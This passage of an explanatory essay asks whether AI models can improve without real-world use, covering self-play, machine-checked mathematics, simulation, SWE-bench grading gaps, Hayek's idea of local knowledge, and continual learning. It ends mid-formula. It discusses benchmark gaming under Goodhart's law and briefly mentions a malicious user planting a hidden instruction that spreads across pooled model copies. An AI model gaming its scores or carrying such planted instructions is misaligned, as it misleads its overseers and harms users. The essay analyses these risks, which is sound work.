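In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game. Suppose a chess program starts by moving almost at random. The rules determine who won each game, and training then makes the winner's moves more likely and teaches the program which positions tend to lead to a win. The new version then plays itself again. Its opponent is always as good as it is, so the practice gets harder as the program improves, and the program needs no human games. AlphaZero learned this way.

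For mathematics problems, a checker replaces the opponent. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to add up all the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5. Four attempts reach 233,168, and most of the others reach 266,333 because they count multiples of 15 twice. A short program calculates the sum, then gives the four correct attempts a score of 1 and the rest 0, so the average is 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the correct attempts, which are 0.75 above average, and slightly away from the others, which are 0.25 below. The model gets better at avoiding double counting, and the developer can move on to harder versions.

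This checker tests only the final number, so it would also reward a lucky guess. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is much stricter because it lets a computer check every step of a proof.

A model can also set its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote short programs and then worked out a missing output, input or piece of code. Running the code checked its answers. The model got the most reward for setting problems that it could solve only some of the time. Two 7-billion-parameter versions improved on mathematics tests by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points, although they had practised only on code. The method needed no new human examples, but it still relied on the large amount of human text that both versions had learned from in pretraining.

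### Mathematics without customers

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond what people had managed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025, and no more than four in any one year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI is not mainly good at finding exceptions to proposed rules.

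In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, after trying about 4,000 problems. Customers played no obvious part in finding these proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) disagrees with the group but knows of no direct practical use for any of the results.

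Checking a proof can take much less work than producing it. One of the papers takes 199 pages to prove a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement takes only nine lines of Lean. A mathematician has to confirm that those nine lines mean the right thing, and the computer checks the rest. Not all research mathematics can be checked this way yet. At release, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) notes that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

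A model can get better at proving theorems whether or not anybody reads the proofs, but a flood of machine-made papers may be a serious problem for mathematicians. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that such a flood will use up the attention this takes.

It is much less clear how the models behind these results were trained. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing time, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but does not describe the training data. The company's models do not seem to be narrow theorem-provers. An OpenAI mathematician told The Washington Post that an earlier solution, to a problem posed by Paul Erdős, came from a general model that had not been fine-tuned for mathematics. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT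 on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, and believes this improves ChatGPT's general capabilities.

A dispute in September raised the question of whether data from real use had helped OpenAI solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI had used about 10,000 AI agents at once to solve it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems for almost a year, and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and did not get an answer. OpenAI later said that it had not accessed the pair's data. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company thought de-identified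 data from their use was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but could not rule it out. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, found no evidence that the data had helped.

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the training behind the 32 results used only machine checking. The best-documented case is an older system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs. Another model turned roughly a million ordinary problems into 80 million formal ones, and AlphaProof practised on these with Lean checking its proofs. It then solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to backlist's *AlphaProof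 Nexus solves open Erdős problems*, a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each, and solved nine. People supplied AlphaProof's starting knowledge and the original million problems, but none of that had to come from customers.

### From code to running a shop

Code is the next easiest case because a computer can run it. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained one model both to plant faults in working software and to repair them. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults that people had reported in public software projects, and by 7.8 points on a harder test. It also did better than a model trained on problems that people had written, so practice on invented faults carried over well to real ones.

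But passing the tests is only part of a programmer's job. Reed points out that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. A fix can work but be hard to read or ignore the project's conventions. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor have also found human users harder to simulate than computers. Simulated coding sessions have worked very well for training Composer, and they think coding is much easier to simulate than robotics, but simulating the user remains their greatest difficulty. A model that plays the user will get some things wrong, and Composer would learn those mistakes too.

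Office software is harder to simulate than code because the rules are often specific to one business. A copy of a contracts program can reproduce every button without showing which clauses need a director's approval. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Ironclad, which makes contracts software, work together to turn difficult contracting workflows into training tasks. OpenAI evidently thinks it needs outside knowledge to build these tasks, though one well-informed partner can supply a lot of it.

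With some records of software in use, a developer may be able to train a model to imitate the software. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on recorded sessions to predict what a website would do after each click. Agents then practised on the predictions. On WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, these agents beat those trained by other methods by more than 30%. This is encouraging, but WebArena is itself a simulation, so no user loses money when an agent orders the wrong thing.

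Simulated people are less reliable. An AI company might have one chatbot play a customer while another practises serving it, but chatbots are unusually easy customers, which tend to explain what they want clearly and cooperate until the job is done. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used people's messages from the WildChat collection to train a small model to behave more like real users. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o help simulated users with coding and mathematics. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% of the time with the more realistic model. A developer relying on the easier simulation would have overestimated GPT-4o's success rate by about 17 percentage points, though GPT-4o is old and newer models probably cope better with awkward users.

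The researchers built the better simulated user from records of real users' conversations. This partly supports Reed, because they could not have written that simulated user from first principles. But they needed the conversations only once, and can now run the simulated user as often as they like.

Robots have to deal with friction, soft objects and imperfect cameras, which are hard to simulate exactly. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained robots on a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations. Adding the simulated ones improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38%, even where the simulation looked noticeably different from the real scene. Simulation reduced the amount of real data a task required, but the robots still needed real demonstrations.

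Running even a small business combines most of these difficulties. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once. Andon Labs and Anthropic then had the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, and the model lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and staff talked it into discounts. In the simulation, a demand formula had determined what customers bought, but the shop's customers could message the model and haggle.

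Neither model had trained in the simulator, so this comparison shows only that a good simulated result can be a poor guide to a real one. Both models are long out of date. In a second phase later in 2025, with newer models and better tools, the shop had few loss-making weeks. The first month had already revealed much that a simulator could include, such as customers who ask for discounts.

### Above the level of human experts

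Forethought calls the best data that a developer could easily get from human experts or their existing work the "human-quality ceiling". A leading scientist's demonstration of how to design an experiment would be close to the ceiling, and a good student's would be below it. Up to the ceiling, a developer can improve its data by drawing on skill that people already have, for example by filtering out bad web pages, paying bankers for worked examples, or having a model rebuild a program that people wrote. Above it, AI has to make better examples than any it has seen, because there is nobody left to copy.

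A developer can create training data by letting a model think for longer. Suppose the model solves 20% of a set of problems in a minute and 50% in an hour. The developer keeps the hour-long answers that pass a check and trains the model to reach them faster. If the model can then solve 35% in a minute, it may solve problems in an hour that it couldn't solve before. The developer can repeat the process for as long as it keeps working, though each round uses scarce computing power. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that letting a model think for hours had brought surprising gains before the 2025 Olympiad.

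The other way is to set harder problems. Even when nobody can solve a problem, it is often possible to check a proposed answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems for which a program can test any proposed solution, and Epoch AI sells access to the programs. A correct solution to one of these would be training data that no human has been able to produce. Fortune (2026) reports that in July AI resolved a mathematical problem that had been open since 1939, and that people had verified the result by the next morning.

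For training, a problem only has to be difficult and have an answer that a computer can check, and a model can generate many of those. Open problems that lead mathematicians somewhere fruitful might still run out. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), worries that AI is mining them in a "non-renewable fashion".

Forethought expects a one-time slowdown as AI passes the ceiling, because making better data is harder than collecting it. The effect may be small, it adds, since data in many fields has already been getting close to the ceiling, plausibly without any slowdown. Mathematics fits this, since AI's results there sped up after it overtook people. But the pattern may not hold in other fields. Lean can check a proof that no human could have found, whereas an answer graded with a doctor's marking scheme may lose marks for recommending a treatment better than any the doctor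 knows.

### What happens when models learn from their own output

Training a model on AI-written text can make the model worse if nothing checks the text. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in one of every 10,000 human documents. If a model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 10,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If so, the next model, trained only on those documents, may never learn it. Over several generations, rare facts and styles disappear and errors accumulate.

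In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. The output became steadily worse, but the decline was minor when they kept a tenth of the original text in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) avoided the collapse by adding each round's output to the earlier data instead of replacing that data. This is closer to what a company would do, since it has no reason to throw away its human text.

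In a larger experiment, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and AI-generated text (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*). Models trained only on AI-reworded web pages learned no faster than those trained on the original pages. But models trained on one-third reworded text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy at predicting text 5 to 10 times faster, at least with a lot of data. Training only on AI-written textbooks gave notably worse results in many subjects.

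Human text is therefore valuable even when AI can write an unlimited amount, but it doesn't have to be new. None of these experiments needed customers, and they mostly tested unchecked text. In the mathematics example, the checker threw out 12 of the 16 attempts, so the remaining four contained information that the model did not reliably have before. Self-play adds information in the same way, because the rules of the game determine who wins.

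### Simulating what nobody yet understands

Reed's main objection to simulation is that building good practice for a job requires the understanding that the practice is meant to supply. He asks how Claude 8 could tell whether a new algorithm had made Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States if its only evidence was the laboratory's own test of that ability.

People or computers can know enough to recognise a good result without knowing how to get one. In mathematics, nobody had to understand the 199-page proof before writing the nine lines that state what it had to prove. The rules of chess fit on a page, and AlphaZero used them to discover strategies that no grandmaster had taught it. Engineers can often simulate an aircraft wing well before they know which shape is best.

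The objection is much stronger for the presidency, where the result depends on how voters react. Researchers could partly test a simulated electorate, for example by building it from records up to 2016 and checking how well it predicts the 2020 and 2024 elections. This would use real outcomes without waiting for a new election. But there have been few presidential elections, and a simulation that fits them all could still be wrong about a candidate who tries something new. A simulated shop is easier to test, because a retailer may have records of millions of sales.

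Reed's example of failed preparation is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning, and his plans are usually useless within five minutes. He has the complete rules but cannot simulate the other players. A computer could play the game against itself millions of times, but it would mostly learn to deal with opponents that play as it does. That works in chess, where a good move is good against any opponent, but is riskier in a game of alliances.

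Meta ran into this problem with Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate with and betray one another. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* that an AI trained purely by self-play may settle on habits that make no sense to human allies. They therefore kept Cicero's planning close to how people play, and it finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. This required records of tens of thousands of human games from a website where people had been playing one another for years.

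## What can be found out only by acting in the world

Cicero's developers could draw on years of recorded human games. Most jobs have no such record. Reed thinks a laboratory that develops AI in isolation therefore cannot tell whether its model is getting better at work the laboratory never observes, and that the model lacks knowledge that exists only outside the laboratory or does not exist anywhere yet.

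### When the score and the work come apart

A developer can train a model only towards something that can be scored, and the score is always a substitute for what the developer wants. At first, the easiest way to raise the score is usually to do better work. Later, some of the remaining ways to raise it don't involve better work, and training will reinforce those too. A closed laboratory would have trouble detecting this problem, known as Goodhart's law, because it sees only the score. A developer that also sees the model's work in real use can notice when the score rises but the work doesn't improve.

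Reed's main evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 faults from 12 software projects. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives the unrepaired code and a description of the fault, and writes a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests, one to check that the patch fixes the fault and one to check that everything else still works. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the official version.

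METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches were written by people and which by AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions clearly vary, and METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted, for example, would score 50%.

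Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the program did, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not fix the fault.

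This is strong evidence that the benchmark overstated how useful the models were. It is weaker evidence of Goodhart's law, which predicts that the gap between the automatic scores and the maintainers' scores will widen as developers raise the automatic ones. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the gap narrowed. Reed writes that developers can raise SWE-bench scores without raising merge rates, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The models also had only one attempt at each fault and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, and all five are now more than a year old.

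Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests for one specific change, so the tests may reject other good solutions. METR checked 27 faults for this problem and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one, so strictness probably explains little of the gap.

### How many real checks are enough

METR found the gap with four paid reviewers. The reviewers did not have to be customers of an AI company, and nobody had to put the patches into use. Checking a model takes much less data than training it, because a check only estimates how often the model succeeds, while training has to change billions of numbers inside it.

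If a model succeeds about half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate after *n* independent checks is √(0.25 ÷ *n*). That is 5 percentage points after 100 checks and about 3.5 after 200. To detect a ten-point improvement between an old model and a new one, a laboratory would need roughly 200 checks of each, and to detect a five-point improvement it would need about 800 of each. By comparison, Samyani and Jozdien's small experiment on truthfulness used about 51,000 attempts for training.

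Suppose a laboratory ran 400 checks in each of 1,000 occupations, and each check took an expert two hours at $100 an hour. The checks would cost $80 million, which is less than Anthropic now spends on computing in a day.

The laboratory would need new checks, however. If it tried 100 equally good training methods and kept the one that did best on 200 checks, the winner would look about nine points better than it really was, just by luck. A new set of checks would reveal this. If the laboratory kept using the old set to choose between methods, it would end up optimizing for those checks too.

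Expert reviews also have limits. A maintainer can judge a patch by reading it, but a business plan may look excellent and still fail. Reed cites the blogger Scott Alexander for the idea that the only way to test whether Claude 9 runs restaurants better than Claude 8 is to use a real restaurant. A laboratory could open a few, but nobody can simply buy 200 independent outcomes for work like this. The results would also come slowly, and a good location might affect them more than the model does.

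As Reed argues, a completely sealed laboratory could fool itself, but a company has little reason to seal itself off completely. In fields where experts can recognise good work, a few hundred outside checks would expose most of the problem. Where work can be judged only by its results, and those are slow or rare, the company would remain uncertain how good its model was.

### Knowledge that is hard to move

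Reed calls his argument about knowledge "Hayekian", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point first. Both were arguing against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) explains that no planner could gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because it exists only in scattered pieces, often contradictory, held by separate people. Much of it is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For instance, a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers has to know which ships have room. Official statistics leave out such details because they lump together things that differ in place and quality.

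Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions, and that he can learn from prices what he needs to know about the rest of the economy. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they never learn what caused the shortage.

In an essay about who should make decisions, Hayek observes that people spend much of their working lives learning particular jobs after they finish their theoretical training. Many of the facts he discusses go out of date within days, but some of what people learn on the job is skill. A shipping agent who moved from Hamburg to Singapore would have to replace most of those facts, but would keep the skill and still be a good shipping agent. A newly trained AI could look up facts such as the price of tin, but it might not have the skill.

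Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described this kind of skill in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he argued that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but cannot explain how. This is a problem for any laboratory that hopes to learn a trade from textbooks or interviews with experts. It is less of a problem for machine learning, because a network can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs without anyone stating a rule. Polanyi's argument therefore supports Reed's claim that models need examples of the work itself, but it does not show that the examples have to come from customers.

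Some things can be learned only through long use. In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg distinguished learning by doing, in which a manufacturer gets better at making a product, from learning by using, which begins when customers have it. His main example was aircraft, because engineers could not fully predict how such complicated machines would perform and wear over years of service. Two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954 after ground tests had failed to reveal the danger. Investigators then put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. Within weeks, the metal cracked from fatigue. The laboratory could reproduce years of wear quickly, but engineers learned which test mattered only after the crashes.

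von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, ask why people find such problems so hard to spot before a product is in use. They studied new factory machines that had worked well in the development laboratory and then failed in the factory. One used a camera to find metal patterns on circuit boards. The factory had sent the laboratory some sample boards, which were green, but it also used light-yellow ones, and the camera could not see the patterns clearly against yellow. The factory staff knew that their boards came in different colours but had no idea that it mattered.

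Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, calls information "sticky" when it is costly to move to the place where somebody needs it. The colour of a circuit board is barely sticky, since it fits in a one-line email. But nobody knew both how the camera worked and what the boards looked like. In *The Problem-Solving Process*, von Hippel describes trial and error as a cycle. The developer thinks of a solution, builds prototypes of the solution and of the place where people will use it, tests them together, and studies what went wrong. The green samples were a faulty prototype of the factory. In *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) also find that different settings contain different clues about a problem.

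A very capable AI might have asked the factory for an example of every board it used. It would still have needed a factory to ask, but one factory would have been enough to find this fault.

### Preferences that do not exist yet

Reed's strongest claim, which he calls speculative, is that some of the necessary information does not exist until people act in a market. Before a new kind of product goes on sale, most people have not thought about what they would pay for it, and their answer may depend on what their friends buy. Reed concludes that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not produce this information in advance.

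He is probably right about some products, but nobody else has the data either, so human founders also have to launch on a guess. Better founders guess better or correct their wrong guesses faster. Superintelligence only has to be much better than the best people, so it does not require knowledge that nobody could have. If the best investors picked a successful start-up one time in five and an AI did so two times in five, the AI would be far better than any of them even though most of its picks failed.

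A laboratory can also create a small market by offering a new product to 500 people, who have to spend their own money, and seeing how many buy it. The laboratory would learn about preferences that did not exist the week before, without waiting for the whole economy to adopt the product. This would work less well for a social network, which people join mainly because people they know are already there.

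### Missing facts and missing ability

Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who disputes the claim that new technologies always take a long time to integrate into the economy. Byrnes argues that highly skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants integrate immediately, and that a sufficiently general AI could do whatever they do. "Immediately" is an exaggeration, since a foreign doctor may wait years for a licence. But immigrants do start businesses in countries where they don't at first know the suppliers or the tax rules, and they learn what they need as they go.

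The argument assumes an AI that already has the immigrants' abilities. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, learning new skills and controlling unfamiliar robots after very little practice. He says that the language models of the time would "crash and burn" if they tried to run a company for years. His argument is a good answer to the claim that an AI would need every firm's local facts before it could be useful. It does not show that an AI could acquire these abilities in a data centre, because the immigrants acquired theirs through years of real work in another country.

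A laboratory could test whether a model lacks facts or ability by giving it three similar, unfamiliar jobs in turn: one with no local information, one with a full written briefing, and one where it has to get the same information by questioning the staff. If the model does the job well once it has the briefing, it was only missing facts. If it does equally well when it has to ask, it can also find the facts for itself. If it fails even with the briefing, it lacks the ability, and more facts will not help much. GPT-6.2 Astra's difficulty in working out what its users want looks more like missing ability, since it could have asked them.

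The distinction blurs in jobs that depend on long experience. After hundreds of negotiations, a negotiator may sense when the other side is bluffing. The negotiator learned a few facts about particular people from each one, but together they produced a skill. Reed's argument is most likely to be right about skills like this, which people build up from many encounters that nobody recorded.

### Four jobs outside the data centre

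The clearest case of missing facts is joining a new firm, where an employee has to learn which manager really makes the decisions and which customer always pays late. Patel expects that a truly human-like AI could read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes. Some facts won't be in any file, so the AI will have to ask about them or learn them by making a few mistakes. But such facts are useful only at that firm, so a laboratory gains almost nothing by collecting them in advance. It needs to teach the model how to settle into a new firm, which people usually get reasonably good at after a few jobs.

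Raising investment depends more on skill. A founder can find out which funds have money left by asking around, and an AI could do the same. Pitching is harder to learn, because there may be only a few dozen suitable investors, and an AI cannot pitch to the same one 64 times to see which attempt works best. A laboratory could hire former investors for practice pitches, but it would learn only what they say they would do when their money is not at risk. AI companies have some real experience from raising billions of dollars for themselves, but this comes from only a handful of deals, and investors may be more willing to back a famous laboratory than an unknown firm.

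Reed's example of an election is the hardest to measure, because presidential elections are too rare for comparing two models. But human candidates have hardly any practice at this task either. Dwight Eisenhower and Donald Trump both won the presidency without having held elected office. They must have relied on skills developed elsewhere and on what they learned from polls and crowds during the campaign. This weakens the claim that the practice has to come from the same task, but both men had spent decades dealing with people in the real world. A laboratory could get better measurements from smaller contests, since Americans fill roughly half a million elected offices. It could offer its model's advice to randomly chosen candidates in local races and compare their results with those of the other candidates. This would be real deployment on a small scale, and many voters would object to it.

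A laboratory can test only some of what makes a drone effective in a war. Reed accepts that today's AI could help design better drones, but doubts that Claude 8 could produce a superior one without hearing from soldiers at the front or seeing its first prototypes crash. An AI company could build and crash prototypes itself, but it could not reproduce the enemy, who may respond to a successful design with a new kind of jamming. Nobody can look up which drone will work best in two months, because that partly depends on what the enemy does before then.

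Human engineers have the same problem and rely on reports from the front. They do not need millions of reports, because if several crews say their drones lose the signal at the same distance, the designers know what to work on. The AI would need a continuing supply of such reports because the enemy keeps adapting. An army would also have to agree to share them. Reed reasonably concludes that holders of such data have more bargaining power than they realise and should use that power, as he thinks Ukraine already does.

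### Where experiments can replace customers

Biology also requires contact with the world, but much of that contact can happen in a laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that a partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 small proteins that the models had each designed to attach to one of five targets. Of these, 35 (about 11%) attached to the right target. One target accounted for 18 of the successes and another for only one. In a separate task, the models redesigned the parts of an antibody that grip its target, and 70% of 182 designs worked.

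The other 287 small proteins failed even though specialised software had already helped to choose the candidates. If a computer could have identified the failures, there would have been little point in making them. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* acknowledges that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores mean more useful proteins. Reed's argument about measurement therefore applies to proteins too. But OpenAI got its answer from a partner's laboratory, without any doctor, patient or drug company having to use the proteins. It also now has 322 results, including the failures, that could help to train a better protein-design model.

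Other companies and laboratories are working in the same way. For *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) put the working knowledge behind such a project into a single set of instructions, which Claude used to run the design work. Claude succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a DNA-copying method 79-fold over several rounds of experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how connecting the model to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. There, the model can propose experiments, have them run, and use the results to decide what to try next. This is close to the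 trial-and-error cycle that von Hippel describes, and it involves no customers.

These experiments work because the laboratory can bring in everything the result depends on. A protein attaches to its target in much the same way whichever laboratory runs the test. But attaching is only one step towards a medicine. The protein might also attach to the wrong things, break down too quickly, or have no useful effect on the disease. A laboratory can investigate much of this in cells and animals, but it eventually needs a clinical trial to find out whether the drug is safe and helps people who are ill. A trial is still an experiment rather than deployment feedback, but the developer needs regulators to approve it, patients to volunteer, and enough time for the drug to affect their illness. Even a successful trial may miss a side effect that appears only once in 100,000 patients, and doctors may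 discover it only after the drug is in wide use.

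## Learning on the job and pooling it across copies

When doctors discover a drug's rare side effect, they can change what they prescribe. An AI model that gives medical advice usually can't learn in the same lasting way, because its developer freezes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model it did well in a chat doesn't change those weights. If Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database. With continual learning, the model itself would keep improving as it worked.

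### Notes, long contexts and retraining

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) thinks people who try to teach today's models are stuck with a method that would never work for the saxophone. A student starts to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions based on what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. She will fail however good the instructions become, because playing well takes practice that changes the player.

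Notes work well for facts that fit in a sentence, such as where a customer wants invoices sent, but less well when nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid improvements they had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reasons for them.

A long context window avoids that problem by keeping the full record. Models do learn within a session, but they lose what they learned when it ends. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions became useful only after he had rewritten several paragraphs, and that improvement disappeared with the session. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he considers whether a window could grow to hold a new employee's first six months. One difficulty is memory. Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, needs about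 320 kilobytes for every token in its window. At that rate, an AI employee that took in a million tokens a day (an invented figure) would need about 40 terabytes for 125 working days. Engineers have found ways to reduce the memory needed, and Patel doubts that the design of the network is the fundamental problem.

Periodic retraining changes the model's weights and can happen often, as Cursor's five-hour loop shows. But Cursor's Tab needs the combined reactions of all its users, and it learns the same thing for all of them. Patel has not yet seen a product that retrains this way to learn different things for different users. A new employee, by contrast, can learn how one firm works from a few months there.

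Some researchers doubt that this gap matters much. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Better memory between moves has already made a large difference in ARC-AGI-3's games, though a game is much shorter than six months in a job.

### Why lasting learning is difficult

A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers, so changing them to teach it something new can damage what it learned earlier. Researchers have known about this "catastrophic forgetting" for more than 35 years. Developers reduce it by mixing old examples with new ones, or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original numbers and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook. They can change a recipe, but it would take far too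 many to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Google has tried another design, Nested Learning, in which some parts of the network change quickly and others hold steady.

Experts disagree about how serious forgetting is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. Google tested it only on models with at most 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of a leading model's size.

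The model also has to work out which of its actions led to a result. Suppose an AI lawyer loses a case after eight months. It has to learn from that single result about thousands of decisions, many of them good. A conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) argues that reducing a long interaction to one score throws away most of the information about which decisions helped. A developer can get around this in a coding exercise by starting a thousand copies from the same point and comparing what they do, but nobody can replay a court case that way.

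Self-distillation, the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues applied to users' complaints, offers a partial solution. A model with a whole week's work in its context could teach a copy of itself that lacks that context, providing a training signal for every token instead of one for the week. But if the first model has drawn a wrong conclusion from the week, training will make that permanent too.

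Merging what different copies have learned is harder still. Suppose one copy works for a shipping agent and another for a hospital. Learning changes the same billions of numbers differently in each copy, and averaging the two sets could produce a model that is worse at both jobs. The developer could instead train one model on the records from both, but it would need both customers' permission. Beren Millidge suggested to Patel a similar arrangement, in which specialised agents go out to work and a central "hive mind" model periodically absorbs what they have learned. Pooling would also spread bad lessons. For example, a malicious user might plant a hidden instruction in one copy that all the others then inherit.

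A company could avoid merging by running a separate version for each customer, but this is expensive for small customers because a model uses its chips efficiently only when it handles many requests at once. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text to run efficiently. A large firm's staff and agents might generate that many, but one person with a private version could need a hundred times as much computing for the same work.

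### The broadly deployed intelligence explosion

If developers could solve these problems, Patel thinks AI might become superintelligent through work alone. Copies would take jobs throughout the economy, learn them as people do, and combine what they learned, so in effect one AI would be learning every job at once. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could happen quickly even if nobody improved the algorithms further. Ten thousand copies working for a month would together gain more than 800 years of experience, compared with about 40 in a person's whole career. People would then give the improved model more and harder work, and it would learn from that too.

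In this scenario, customers supply the improvement that Forethought expects from automated researchers. The scenario only partly supports Reed, because it shows how real use could be enough to produce superintelligence, but AI might also reach superintelligence without real use.

The explosion could be slow if learning takes a lot of computing power. A reader made this point in a comment on Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, using a rough estimate that a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime. Training runs were heading for 10²⁷, about 3,000 times as many, so an AI that learned as much as a person from each calculation would become vastly superhuman almost at once. The reader thought it more likely that AI would automate its own research before it could learn that efficiently.

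Patel himself expects diminishing returns as more copies do the same job. He would not be surprised if the gains followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the number of copies has the same proportional effect. To see what this would mean, suppose that the share of tasks a consulting AI fails is

failure rate = 40% × *N*^(−0.3),

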